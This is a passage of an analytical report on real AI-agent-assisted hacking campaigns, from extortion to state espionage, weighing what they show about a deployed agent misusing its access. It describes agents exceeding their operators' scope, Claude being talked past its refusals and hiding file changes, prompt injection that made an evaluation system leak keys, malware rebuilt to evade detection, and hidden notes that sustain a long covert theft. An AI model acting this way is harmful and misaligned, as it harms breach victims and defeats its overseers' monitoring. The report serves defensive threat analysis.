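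I'd expect it to be a bigger obstacle for some crimes than for others. A false password fails as soon as someone tries it, and the agents were already trying credentials as a matter of routine, so they could have caught many of those errors unaided. Nothing fails when an agent files a public document under "secrets". Somebody who knows the subject has to notice. Espionage is therefore a hard case for an unreliable agent, because so much of the product is information whose value only a reader can judge. An agent that wanted to copy its employer's customer database would get much clearer feedback on whether it had succeeded. (It would get rather less on whether anyone had seen it.)

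### The case against Anthropic's report

Many security researchers thought that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated the campaign's importance. The success rate was low, at roughly 10 to 17% according to SC Media, and Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raised the possibility that hackers using traditional methods would have broken into more of the 30 targets. The tools were old, and defenders already knew how to detect them. Many researchers compared the use of AI to Metasploit and SEToolkit, long-established hacking toolkits that are useful but, in their view, did not make hackers much more capable or their attacks much more severe. The harness also took human labour to build, so Claude seems to have been another labour-saving tool for people who were already skilled hackers.

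Outsiders also had no way to check Anthropic's account, because the company published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations look for the same intruder on their own networks. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported that its requests for technical information went unanswered, and quoted one researcher who dismissed the account as "marketing guff". CyberScoop reported that Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but pointed out that outsiders could not tell which tasks the AI had sped up, which ones standard tools could have done, or how often humans had to step in.

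I think the complaint about evidence is mostly right. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms and research labs, and Graham told Congress that the recipients included other AI developers. So some outsiders had the means to check, but that doesn't help anyone who has only the public account. The attribution to China has the same weakness. Anthropic cited the group's network infrastructure and choice of targets as well as its office hours, but it held back some of its evidence, and China's foreign ministry, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*, said that the company had made the accusation without any. (For present purposes it matters less which country the operators worked for than how good they were, though a state-backed team would presumably have been better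 than most.)

The success rate seems to me a weaker objection. We don't know how often the same people would have succeeded by hand against the same targets, so we have nothing to compare 10 to 17% with. Anthropic also detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack and spent the next ten days banning accounts, so some attempts may have run out of time. Rob Joyce, a former director of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, said bluntly that the campaign worked, according to Joyce Cyber's *RSA Vulnerability Talk Coverage* (2026). Some attackers can also tolerate a low success rate. Uren (2025), in *AI-Powered Espionage Will Favor China*, argued that a group with many possible victims can accept an assistant that sometimes blunders, but a spy agency that wants one particular person's secrets can't.

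For judging an agent that is already inside a network, it would be more useful to know how often these agents achieved their objectives after breaking in, but a handful of break-ins is too few to give a meaningful rate.

Dan Tentler, a specialist in complex breaches, had a different doubt. He refused to believe that attackers could get such obedient work out of models that frustrate everyone else. But legitimate researchers were getting comparable results at about the same time. CyberScoop reported that a team at New York University had automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a similar framework. Another witness at the December hearing, the security investor Michael Coates, cited Stanford research in which an autonomous agent beat nine out of ten human testers on a live network.

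Uren replied to the point about ordinary tools that the innovation was in the framework, and that the campaign looked more like a research project on AI-run espionage than a regular intelligence operation. One would expect such a project to use open-source tools. Anthropic also says that the agents read scans, decided which flaws looked promising and wrote new code to exploit them, which Metasploit does not do. The use of ordinary tools also makes the campaign better evidence about honest agents. If GTG-1002 had depended on a ministry's secret malware, no company's coding assistant could have repeated its work, but it used programs that any agent with a command line and an internet connection could download for free.

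Klein, Anthropic's own investigator, gave an account that supports the sceptics on human preparation. He later told an audience that the operation was "fairly easy" once the group had built the system, and that the human had "become the supervisor". This fits the view that building the system was the hardest part. The campaign therefore shows what Claude could do inside a system that skilled people had designed for attacking networks, which is much less than showing what it could do without that preparation.

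Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why Chinese state hackers would use a closely watched American model when they could use a private one. She suspected that they wanted to be seen. If so, this campaign may be a poor guide to what more discreet groups do. Lawfare's *Fighting AI Cyberattacks Starts with Knowing They're Happening* (2026) points out that Anthropic caught the campaign only because it ran on a platform the company monitors.

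### What later cases confirmed

Much of what looks like later confirmation repeats Anthropic's report. The MITRE ATT&CK entry lists the group's techniques but takes nearly all of them from that report. It is a little more cautious about who was responsible, with "likely China nexus". *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) says the campaign "settled a question that had been theoretical until then", also relying on Anthropic's account. The headline of the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) called the operation "AI-assisted, partially autonomous", which I think is about right.

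Newer cases are better evidence for the general claim that agents can carry out such operations on their own. *BlueSTAR* (2026), a paper on automated defence, discusses GTG-1002 alongside a breach that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed in July 2026. AI agents being evaluated carried out that intrusion from end to end, in thousands of actions. Anthropic reported three similar incidents within days. Together with JadePuffer, the ransomware operation from the same month, these cases make it hard to argue that agents will always need a human to approve the main steps. They don't show that the agents of September 2025 could have managed without one, since models improved a lot over the next ten months.

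An agent can also work autonomously and still fail to break in. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated a Chinese-speaking hacker who used the Chinese model DeepSeek as an agent. It found targets, fetched tools and launched attacks without human intervention, but the confirmed impact came from the hacker's manual work. Anthropic says the agents in the GTG-1002 campaign did break in. Of all its claims about the campaign, I would most like to see a victim confirm this one.

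## Data theft and extortion that began from stolen credentials

GTG-1002's agents had to find a way into each network before they could steal anything. An agent whose operator already has a stolen credential can skip that step, so it starts in roughly the same position as a company's own agent.

Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing data and threatening to leak it, started most of their intrusions with stolen credentials. Other operators more often broke in through a flaw, but they soon had working credentials too. Once logged in, the agents in all these cases had some idea of what to look for but had to find it in an unfamiliar network.

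### One extortionist and 17 organisations

The extortionist whom Anthropic calls GTG-2002 targeted at least 17 organizations in about a month in the summer of 2025. They included government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions, a mix that suggests the attacker chose whatever was accessible. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access gateways, which staff use to log in from outside the office, and sorted the results by country and technology.

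Inside a network, the agent identified the most important servers, such as databases and the machines that manage user accounts, and extracted several sets of credentials from them. It then copied data from victims that included a defence contractor, healthcare providers and a financial institution. The stolen data included social security numbers, bank details, patient records and documents subject to American arms-export rules.

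According to Anthropic, the agent also estimated what the stolen data was worth and wrote "profit plans" that compared several ways of making money from each victim: blackmailing the organisation, selling the data to other criminals, or blackmailing the people whose details were in it. The operator didn't encrypt anything, as ransomware gangs do, and relied on the threat of publication. The ransom notes quoted the victim's exact financial figures and number of employees, gave a deadline of 48 to 72 hours, and mostly demanded between $75,000 and $500,000 in bitcoin, though a few demanded more. Anthropic doesn't say whether anybody paid, and the demands alone don't show whether the agent's valuations were accurate.

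The operator decided to commit extortion, and gave the agent a file of standing instructions. Anthropic calls the file a guide to the operator's preferences, and says that the agent still decided how to get into networks, which data to take and how to word the demands. That may understate the file's importance. Anthropic published a simulated version of it, which includes methods for collecting credentials, a list of things to look up after getting in, and a seven-step checklist for each new network. An agent with no such file would have had to think of all that for itself. (It probably could have, at least in part, since these are standard methods that any security textbook covers. But this case doesn't test it.)

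Anthropic also describes the agent in two different roles. It calls Claude Code an "active operator" in the summary, but in the passage on moving through networks it describes Claude Code as giving guidance and support during live intrusions. The published account doesn't count the commands or prompts that would show how often the agent played each role.

### From one token to a whole cloud account

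GTG-50014 is a label for several groups of suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, each with its own tools. Their activity is the best evidence here of what agents do with credentials, partly because the operators had so many.

One French-speaking operator used ten rented cloud machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and keys that programmers had left in the code. A second search targeted organisations that use the code-sharing site GitHub. It produced a stream of stolen access tokens, which are credentials that let a user or program connect without presenting a password each time. Most of the breaches that Anthropic could confirm for this operator began with credentials from these two searches. The affiliates tested whether each credential still worked before using or selling it, and graded some for resale.

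One working credential then led to others. Companies store keys in many places because their programs need to log in to each other, and an intruder who can read one store may find a key to a more important one. Anthropic describes affiliates copying whole stores of secrets, converting ordinary tokens into administrator tokens, and following a supplier's connections to its customers. They also created new credentials so that they would keep access after the victim cancelled the stolen one.

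In one intrusion, this process took the attackers from a single stolen developer token to full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment in roughly three hours. In another, at an enterprise software company, the attackers went from first access to bulk data theft within hours. These figures are among the most useful for judging what a trusted agent could do, because a developer token is the kind of credential a company gives its coding agent, and many such agents now spend more than three hours on one task.

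Another affiliate specialised in attacking suppliers. It breached a software-as-a-service provider (a company that runs software for its customers over the internet) and extracted data belonging to roughly 200 of the provider's customers. It then stole more than 2,100 sets of tokens, spanning more than 40 companies' separate areas of Microsoft's cloud, in about 34 hours. Anthropic says that agents did nearly all of the work.

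The 2,100 tokens came from a session store, where a service keeps the credentials of everyone currently logged in, so the agents almost certainly didn't need a separate break-in for each one. The number mainly reflects how many credentials the provider kept in one place. The harder part for the agents was finding the store, recognising it and getting into it, and "nearly all of the work" suggests that they did most of that too. It would be useful to know how many instructions the operator typed during those 34 hours, but Anthropic hasn't published that.

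At a second software provider, the attacker got in through a website flaw, gained higher privileges and took data from thousands of the provider's customers. Anthropic describes a smaller role for Claude in this attack, saying it helped the attacker understand the provider's login systems, create privileged tokens and build tools to copy data in bulk.

The affiliates also took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment-card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the victim into paying. They reached an airline's systems that held tens of millions of passenger records. They claimed they could remotely control the current in an energy company's home car chargers, but the only evidence for this is their own statement. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* repeats Anthropic's main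 figures without confirmation from victims.

In these thefts, the operators collected the credentials, chose whom to rob and handled the extortion. They gave the agent a general goal, such as using a particular company's credential or fetching data from a set of targets. The agent explored the victim's systems, wrote and ran scripts, summarised what it had found and kept going until it had finished. Anthropic says that very often the operator may not have understood those systems at all. Where that was true, the operator can't have supplied the know-how for finding the data, though some of it might have come from the harness.

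(One attacker also claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two of the companies being extorted. Crime has always had its side incomes.)

### A hacktivist's targets and thirty AI companies

In the spring of 2026, a lone French speaker, GTG-50029, used Claude to attack European political parties, media outlets, think-tanks and the companies that supply their software. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the operator broke into at least 14. That is a third of them, about two to three times the success rate that critics calculated for GTG-1002. The difference is weak evidence about the agents, because a think-tank's website is presumably easier to enter than a large technology company, and the models had improved in the meantime.

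The operator ran the campaign for a month on stolen AI keys, so the keys' owners were billed for it and its traffic was mixed in with theirs.

The start of this case is a poorer match for a deployed agent, because the operator often had to break in. The operator got into at least four of the websites through a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a very common program for running websites, and used Claude to develop the method. Anthropic says elsewhere in the same report that none of its cases depended on an entirely novel technique. Both can be true if the flaw was new but the kind of attack was familiar, since a familiar kind of attack can still exploit a flaw that hasn't been fixed.

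What happened after entry is more relevant to what agents could do on their own. Some of the operator's agents explored systems before logging in, some did so afterwards, and others reviewed code or checked findings that different AI models had produced. That checking didn't need a human, and it partly addresses the problem of false findings, which had slowed GTG-1002 the year before. At a platform for managing political campaigns, the operator had agents use a search function that the company had left exposed, and they took about 140,000 records, some of which included people's political opinions.

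The operator took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes in total, including lists of party donors and members, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, and student applications, some from minors. The operator used the data for political ends, combining it with tens of millions of rows from older breaches and building a search engine for it with Claude's help. The operator then published the result on the dark web so that others could search by name for people connected with the targeted movement. A human chose the target and decided to expose these people, but AI did much of the searching, sorting and programming.

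GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal, wanted money at first. In one intrusion, the operator stole about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million by extorting the victim or selling the data. The operator also ran a scheme for opening fraudulent accounts. Then the operator turned to AI companies.

The operator's first success there came against an automated environment that an AI vendor ran for evaluations. The environment had legitimate access to several companies' models because it held the vendor's working keys. The operator got malicious instructions into it, and it handed over the keys. This case complicates the question of whether trusted agents mean well, because an automated system that follows a stranger's instructions can do as much damage as a disloyal one, even if it has no inclination to.

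The operator's own agents then switched automatically to the stolen keys and continued attacking the vendor and several unrelated targets at once. In a later campaign, they attacked roughly 30 AI companies in about four days. Anthropic says that the operator had found one route that worked and repeated it with small changes for each target. That pace is impressive, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 30 companies lost anything.

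Here the human operator kept a file for each target specifying what to attack, then started the workflow. Agents working in parallel looked for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. The system then retested any access they reported and moved on to the next target. The operator also ran a publicly available attack framework whose agents tested and exploited live websites without supervision.

The operator's stated goal was access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released. More than a dozen attempts by different routes all failed. Anthropic was both the intended victim and the source of this account, so it had good reason to report the failure prominently, but it was also best placed to know whether the attempts had failed. It says that the stolen keys all belonged to customers and that the operator never got into Anthropic's own systems. The attempts may have failed because the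 agents weren't good enough, or because no chain of keys led from the customers to the unreleased model. In the second case, a much better agent using the same method might also have failed.

### The breach of Mexican government bodies

The Mexican case has the best published figures on how the work was split, because the attacker's conversations with the models leaked. Researchers at Gambit Security, an Israeli startup, were testing new ways to monitor hackers online when they found publicly available evidence of an attack, including long exchanges with Claude. They disclosed the attack in late February 2026 and published a technical report in April.

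According to SOCRadar's *Claude Code & ChatGPT Used to Steal Millions of Records* (2026), which summarises that report, the attacker compromised nine federal, state and municipal bodies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Gambit doesn't know who the attacker was and doesn't believe a foreign government was involved. Accounts differ on whether the attacker was one person or a small group.

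Over 34 working sessions, the attacker typed 1,088 prompts and Claude Code executed 5,317 commands in response, or about five commands per prompt and 32 prompts per session. Claude also generated about 75% of all the commands run remotely on the victims' machines. GTG-1002's operators, by comparison, made perhaps four to six decisions in each campaign. Many of the attacker's prompts may have been trivial, so they aren't directly comparable to those decisions. But an operator who writes a thousand messages in seven weeks is clearly steering the agent, which makes the Mexican breach a poor example of an agent acting alone.

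The attacker wanted as many government-held identities as possible and often asked the model how to get them. Curtis Simpson, Gambit's chief strategy officer, said in The Star's *Hacker used Anthropic’s Claude to steal Mexican data trove* (2026) that the attacker asked Claude where else such identities might be found and which other systems to look in. The attacker also asked Claude to explain unfamiliar systems. So the human supplied the goal and frequent prompting, while the model supplied some of the plan and much of the knowledge.

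Claude refused at first, and when the attacker wanted logs deleted, it objected that an honest tester would have no need to hide. About 40 minutes after the first refusal, Claude had code running on a live server at the federal tax authority. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* reports that Eyal Sela, Gambit's director of threat intelligence, wrote that Claude kept refusing or resisting some requests throughout the campaign. The attacker must therefore have used some of the 1,088 prompts to argue with Claude, so the number of prompts is a poor measure of how much technical help Claude needed.

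The attacker's software collected information from 305 of the tax authority's internal servers and sent it to a second model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which turned it into 2,597 structured reports. Simpson said that such reports identified which internal targets the operator should attack next and which credentials to use. The attacker then gave the findings back to Claude. GTG-50014's agents did the same job of making sense of an unfamiliar network and finding what was useful in it, and here it happened at a scale that no one person could have matched by reading.

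OpenAI said that its tools had refused the attacker's attempts to break its rules with them. That is hard to reconcile with the 2,597 reports, unless OpenAI meant only the requests that looked like attacks. A request to summarise a server's settings looks like a routine request from an administrator.

### The officials' denials

Several of the supposed victims deny being breached. The tax authority and the electoral institute found no sign of a breach, while Jalisco's government said that only federal networks had been affected, which contradicts both of them. Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) adds that officials said in December they were investigating breaches at various public institutions, though it isn't clear whether these were the same breaches.

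A second security firm, Oasis Security, has examined files from a server that the attacker used. Its report, *Uncovering Claude-Assisted Attacks on Mexico* (2026), describes internal credentials, personal records and about 150 gigabytes of stolen data. The report supports Gambit's account of some of the bodies but doesn't mention others.

| Body | What the attacker took, according to Gambit | Official response, February 2026 | Listed by Oasis Security |
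|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax authority | 195 million taxpayer records | Found no evidence of a breach in its access logs | Yes |
| National electoral institute | 13,800 voter-card records | Had identified no breach in recent months | No |
| Jalisco state government | 50,000 patient records and records of 17,000 domestic-violence victims | Denied a breach | No |
| Mexico City civil registry | About 220 million civil records | No immediate comment | Yes |
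| State of Mexico | 15.5 million vehicle records and 3.6 million property-owner records | No immediate comment | No |
| Michoacán state government | 2.28 million property records | No immediate comment | Yes |
| Tamaulipas state government | Control of its central account system | No immediate comment | Yes |
| Monterrey water utility | 3,500 procurement records and 5,000 bid records | No immediate comment | A water utility, not named |

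(The ninth body was Mexico City's health department, where the attacker got into an email server.)

The tax authority's denial looks the weakest. Oasis found files that appear to come from inside the authority's systems, and Gambit says the attacker had built a service that drew on live tax data, along with a way to forge tax certificates from that data. A search of access logs can also miss an intrusion if entries have been deleted, and the attacker wanted the logs deleted. On one server, while helping the attacker gain full control, Claude changed a file and then restored its dates to make the change harder to notice.

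The denials from Jalisco and the electoral institute deserve more weight, because only Gambit's account contradicts them. That account is very specific about Jalisco, down to the number of database servers, but the detail comes from the attacker's side and Jalisco hasn't confirmed it. Gambit also published its first findings on the day it announced $61 million in funding, so it had a strong interest in a big story. Anthropic investigated and banned the accounts, which confirms that the attacker used Claude but not that any particular loss occurred.

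There is also reason to be cautious about the totals. Mexico has about 130 million people, so 195 million taxpayer records presumably include companies, duplicates and dead people. Whether the attacker took 195 million records or 50 million makes little difference for judging agents. It would matter if the attacker had never got into the tax authority, but that now seems unlikely.

### A water utility's control system

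The part of the Mexican breach most relevant to unprompted behaviour took place at Monterrey's water utility. Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, helped Gambit investigate it and studied more than 350 files, most of them AI-written scripts. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* describes an attacker who had shown no interest in industrial systems and no meaningful knowledge of them.

In January 2026, after getting into the utility's office network, the attacker told Claude to survey it. Without being told to look for one, Claude found a server that connected the office network to the systems for monitoring and controlling the water equipment. It identified the server's purpose, rated it as an important target, read the manufacturer's documentation and listed likely passwords. A large automated attempt to log in with them failed, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the control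 systems.

An agent with a broad order to look around found a much more dangerous target than its operator had in mind, and started working out how to get in. This is about as close as any of these cases comes to an agent abusing access on its own initiative, but it isn't very close, because the agent was already taking part in a break-in and its operator could have expected it to try valuable targets. The episode does show that the agent could recognise the value of something its operator didn't know existed, within hours of getting into the network.

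The agent found a possible entry point but failed to get in. Dragos says that current models don't bring new abilities for attacking industrial equipment, and that it hasn't seen AI carry out the sort of autonomous sabotage that people worry about.

The agents could also be clumsy. Unit 42 followed apparently related activity in Mexico that continued into June 2026. During a break-in at a transport organisation that April, the attackers ran a series of numbered scripts to copy the files that hold a network's passwords, and failed several times before they found a workaround. In a separate campaign against Brazilian financial firms, attackers tried nine versions of the same tool within about two hours. Unit 42 infers from this trial and error that a language model was writing the scripts. That is plausible but not certain, because people in a hurry also number their scripts.

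Persistence of this kind works, but it also produces activity that defenders can notice. This is a bigger problem for a company's own agent than for an intruder, because the company knows which login belongs to the agent.

### Access already held and weak security

Most of what these agents did after logging in would look familiar to a systems administrator. They read settings, worked out which machines depended on which, tried keys they found along the way and exported database tables. An agent asked to find out why a company's billing system has stopped working would need to do many of the same things, so it would be hard to remove this ability from a model and still have one worth deploying. Developers can train a model to refuse to steal, as Claude sometimes did in Mexico, but this makes the model less inclined to steal without removing its ability to do so.

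Anthropic says that humans kept the decisions that mattered most to them: whom to attack, how to make money from it, and whether the results were any good. An agent that already works inside a company could largely do without the first two, and several of these operators had already automated part of the third by having software test whether stolen access worked. But the agent would lack someone like the Mexican attacker to type another prompt whenever the work stalled. Anthropic also reports that a human directed every step in several of its most serious cases, so the size of a theft is weak evidence of how independently the agent worked.

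The bigger reason for caution is that the victims weren't a representative sample of companies. An operator who searches 1.8 million apps for forgotten keys will find firms that forget keys, which are probably careless in other ways too. As an invented example, suppose a developer's stray token leads to full control at 1 company in 100. A gang that tries tokens at 1,000 companies will succeed at about ten, and an investigator who reads only about those ten will think that any token gives full control. An agent with the same kind of token at a randomly chosen company would have a 1% chance of gaining full control.

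That 1% would be too low for many deployed agents, because owners often give them much more than a stray token. The weaknesses the attackers used aren't rare. Anthropic lists stolen credentials, unpatched devices and exposed services, and Gambit found unsupported systems and reused passwords across the Mexican bodies. Such internal carelessness helps an agent that is already inside at least as much as it helps a thief, because the agent doesn't have to get past the company's outer defences.

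Good maintenance can limit how far an agent gets after it breaks in. At the Monterrey utility, the attacker used the same models as in the tax authority breach and tried several ways of moving from the first machines to others, but made little progress. SOCRadar attributes this to quick software patching, better maintenance and more careful handling of passwords.

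## State-linked operations that kept agents running for months

Spies want to read a ministry's mail for years, while a thief can stop once the data is out, so spies have more reason to build a system that runs unattended. Anthropic has described two espionage operations from 2026 that used agents this way. One is GTG-20006, which has links to Russian intelligence. The other is GTG-10007, run by Chinese speakers who probably live in Changsha, in Hunan province. GTG-10007's link to a state is weaker. Anthropic says the material it gathered matched the priorities of state intelligence, but doesn't say that any government directed or paid for the work.

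Anthropic published technical traces of the attackers this time, which critics had said were missing from its account of GTG-1002. Security experts largely applauded the result, according to *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (Martin, 2026), although it gives no figures for the overall scale of misuse.

### Memory, schedules and lead agents

A language model retains nothing from one session to the next unless the earlier information is loaded again. This hardly matters in an attack that lasts an afternoon, but over several months an agent without records would keep surveying the same networks and trying the same passwords that don't work. A harness can prevent this by saving notes to files and loading them when the next session starts. GTG-10007's files held target lists, stolen credentials, the progress of each intrusion and the operators' standing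 instructions, so each session could continue the work of earlier ones.

A scheduled job starts a program at a set time, so nobody has to prompt the agent by hand. Parts of GTG-10007's operation kept running while its owners were away, whereas GTG-1002's agents may have stopped when their operators went to lunch.

The third device is a lead agent, which splits a large job into parts and assigns them to other agents working in parallel. Because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, each agent reads about its own part and the lead agent reads the results. GTG-10007's operators routinely used such "agent swarms" for reconnaissance and for work inside networks they had entered.

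Honest companies use all three devices for the same reasons. With all three, agents in the next session treat a mistake in the notes as fact. If an agent wrongly records that it has a working password for a server, later agents may plan around that password. GTG-10007's operators told the agents looking for software flaws to require evidence, presumably because they had run into this problem.

In May 2026 Google Threat Intelligence Group described another group that gave its agents a memory, a suspected China-linked actor. The agents kept a record of their targets' exposed systems and used it to choose their next tool. The targets were a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Google described the search for weak points but didn't mention any theft.

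### Espionage against Ukraine and its suppliers

The public reports that match Anthropic's findings on GTG-20006 link the actor to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that the American and British governments attribute to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2026) attributes the thefts through hotel Wi-Fi to a branch of Midnight Blizzard and says AI supported "a significant portion" of these operations. Microsoft also thanks Anthropic and OpenAI for helping with the investigation, so its statement about AI may depend partly on what they told it.

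The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They included ministries, defence and intelligence bodies, embassies, think-tanks and arms companies. CyberScoop wrote that the campaign "hit" them, but Anthropic's count includes organisations that appeared only in the group's plans or reconnaissance. (It's also a loose count, since the group scanned the systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations alone.)

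In the confirmed thefts, the group took mail from at least eight organisations, including a national prosecutor's office and a military education institute. In North Africa it used stolen credentials to get into a government technology authority, then copied more than 300,000 national identity records and registry data on over half a million companies. It also stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. The operators spent several days taking the kit apart, with Claude's help according to Martin, and learned how the product was built, which suppliers it depended on and what the manufacturer planned to release.

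Anthropic's account gives a fair idea of which parts ran by themselves.

| Work | What the agents or scheduled jobs did | What the operator did |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Registered web addresses, set up servers, sent emails and watched for victims | Revised the agents' instructions when they needed it |
| Malware | Checked whether security products recognised it, and rebuilt it if they did | Designed the workflow |
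| Intrusions | Ran commands, collected credentials and moved between machines | Chose each target and directed the work |
| Keeping access | Renewed stolen access tokens on a schedule | Nothing while the jobs ran |
| Collection | Copied victims' cloud storage on a schedule, and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data | Directed at least some of the thefts |

Anthropic says the human stepped in mainly to revise "skills", files of reusable instructions for Claude Code. Elsewhere it rates GTG-20006 as only partly autonomous because a human made every targeting decision. Both statements can be true if the first describes the automated workflows and the second describes the break-ins.

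The skills make it harder to judge how much help the agents needed. The attacker in Mexico typed more than a thousand prompts, so anyone with the logs can see the steering. An operator who writes the same advice into a file gives the agent just as much help with far fewer prompts. After months of revision, such a file may contain a good part of what an experienced spy knows about phishing, and counting prompts would miss nearly all of it.

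### Fifty targets and thirteen scheduled agents

Two of GTG-10007's operators were undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The operation was probably less amateurish than that suggests. One of the students had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, and Anthropic doesn't describe the other operators' training. Still, two students are very different from the kind of team that used to run a programme like this.

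The group targeted roughly fifty organisations in fields from education to energy, along with government agencies in several countries. It extracted students' personal data from an education-technology company, and citizens' names, phone numbers and home addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It also got into a retail company's live systems and showed that it could alter them.

That last theft seems to conflict with another of Anthropic's statements, that the operators did their hands-on work exclusively against victims in China. An automated workflow may have fetched the citizen records without an operator taking part, or "exclusively" may be too strong. Either way, the operation outside China was mostly reconnaissance and automated attempts. When the group did get inside a network, its agents worked much as the extortionists' agents did.

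The part with the least human involvement was a fleet of thirteen collection agents. On a schedule, they found and downloaded material from chosen websites, including public American military and government pages such as contract notices. Another process summarised and scored the material, wrote it up in the style of an intelligence report and delivered it to a portal. Anthropic says no human was in the loop.

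This was also a minor crime compared with the theft of 300,000 identity records. Anthropic warns that autonomy makes an operation faster, larger and cheaper, but that the operation's severity depends on many other things, and that a human directed every step of several of the worst compromises. Running unattended for a long time is also weak evidence of ability. Search engines have sent programs round the web unattended since the 1990s, and once someone has written a short script to renew an access token every few hours, running it takes no intelligence. To learn what the agents could do, we need to know what they had to decide unsupervised.

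The agents in these two operations continued a campaign across sessions, looked for unreported flaws, and changed their tools when defenders recognised them. A short attack gives little chance to observe these three abilities. The operators supplied equipment for all three, and Anthropic reports no trial in which the agents worked without it, so the conclusions below about what the agents could do alone are inferred from how the work was organised.

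### Carrying a campaign from one session to the next

Without the memory files, GTG-10007's agents would have begun each session with no information about the campaign. Agents could easily replace such files without the operators' help, because a coding agent can usually create a text file, for example in a forgotten folder, and keep notes in it. Most of the information in the memory files was also the agents' own work, such as lists of systems and credentials they had collected. They could have collected much of it again, though this would have taken time and given defenders more activity to notice.

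The standing instructions are harder to replace because they kept the agent's purpose the same across sessions. In GTG-10007's campaign, the agent began every session with orders to continue the campaign. An agent that misused its access without being asked would have to form the same purpose in each session from its own tendencies, or leave instructions for its later sessions.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent without a note from an earlier session chooses to work on a theft in 1 session out of 50, and that the theft takes ten sessions in a row. If the sessions are independent, the chance that the agent works on the theft in all ten sessions of a given run is (1/50)¹⁰, or about 1 in 100,000 trillion. If the agent can leave a note that later sessions reliably follow, it only has to choose the theft in one session to start it. So an agent that is only occasionally inclined to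 steal depends almost entirely on such notes to carry out a long theft. An agent inclined to steal in every session would need the note much less, and only to keep track of its progress.

Notes are also evidence. GTG-10007 could store its plans openly because the people who owned the machines were the people running the campaign. A company's agent would be writing its plans on its employer's machines, where an administrator or another agent might read them. (It could disguise them, but then its later sessions would have to recognise them.)

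A trusted agent can keep its access more easily than GTG-20006 could, because its employer renews that access routinely. GTG-20006 had to keep renewing stolen tokens because its access was always about to run out.

The agents in these cases therefore show considerable ability to use records, and they would probably keep that ability without the operators' particular files. The cases are much weaker evidence of whether an agent would stick to a purpose of its own for months.

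### Looking for flaws that nobody had reported

GTG-10007's research programme concentrated on a major security product of the kind companies install to detect intruders. The programme found several previously unknown flaws in the product, which the group confirmed in its own laboratory. It also produced working attacks on several families of network and security appliances, and a separate workflow tried to attack governments' appliances of those kinds. One workflow that ran continuously on network appliances found more than a dozen possible new flaws in one month.

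Anthropic doesn't say how many of that dozen turned out to be real. The flaws in the security product are better evidence, although the group confirmed them itself and Anthropic mentions no confirmation from the manufacturer.

The agents examined a product's software, suggested possible weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested the code on a laboratory copy and revised it until it worked. The operators had obtained the software, given the agents tools for reading it and a growing library of notes on past flaws, and built the laboratory.

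The laboratory probably contributed more than anything else on that list. GTG-1002's operators had to check their agents' findings themselves. A laboratory does part of that checking, since an attack on the copy either works or fails. Suppose an agent proposes 200 flaws, of which 10 are real. The operators can test all 200 in the laboratory and keep the 10 working attacks without anyone outside learning about the failures. Otherwise, they could only find the 10 by trying the flaws against real targets, where failed attacks may set off alarms.

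GTG-10007's library probably helped too, though it's hard to say how much. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw attackers experiment with a similar one, built from more than 85,000 real flaws. Google says it steers the model towards mistakes in a program's logic that the model might otherwise not prioritise. If so, the model could already recognise such mistakes, and the library changed where it looked first. Google also saw attackers try out agents alongside deliberately vulnerable practice systems, and saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check attack code.

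Without the laboratory and the library, GTG-10007's agents would probably still have produced suspicions, some of them correct, but they would have had far fewer reliable attacks.

A company's own agent may have this ability even without a criminal's laboratory. Programmers routinely give their coding agents the source code, which is much easier to read than the finished product that GTG-10007 had to take apart, and a test copy of the system on which to try changes. Such an agent is better equipped than the students were to find flaws in its employer's software, but worse equipped to attack another manufacturer's appliances unless it can get a copy.

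An agent with a valid login might not need a new flaw at all. But the criminals' AI-developed exploit that Google intercepted suggests what one could add. The flaw was useful only to someone who already had valid credentials, and it came from a mistaken assumption by the programmer about whom to trust. Google says that the most advanced models are good at spotting mistakes of this kind, which conventional scanners tend to miss because nothing crashes. (The attack code also included an invented severity score, so the model had not become reliable in every respect.)

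### Rebuilding tools after detection

Security products recognise malware partly by its resemblance to software that defenders have seen before. When a spy agency's malware was detected, its programmers therefore used to have to build a replacement, a job that GTG-20006 gave to agents.

The agents checked whether security products recognised the group's malware. If a product flagged something, they modified it and checked again until they had a version that went unrecognised. The system then put that version on disposable servers for use against victims.

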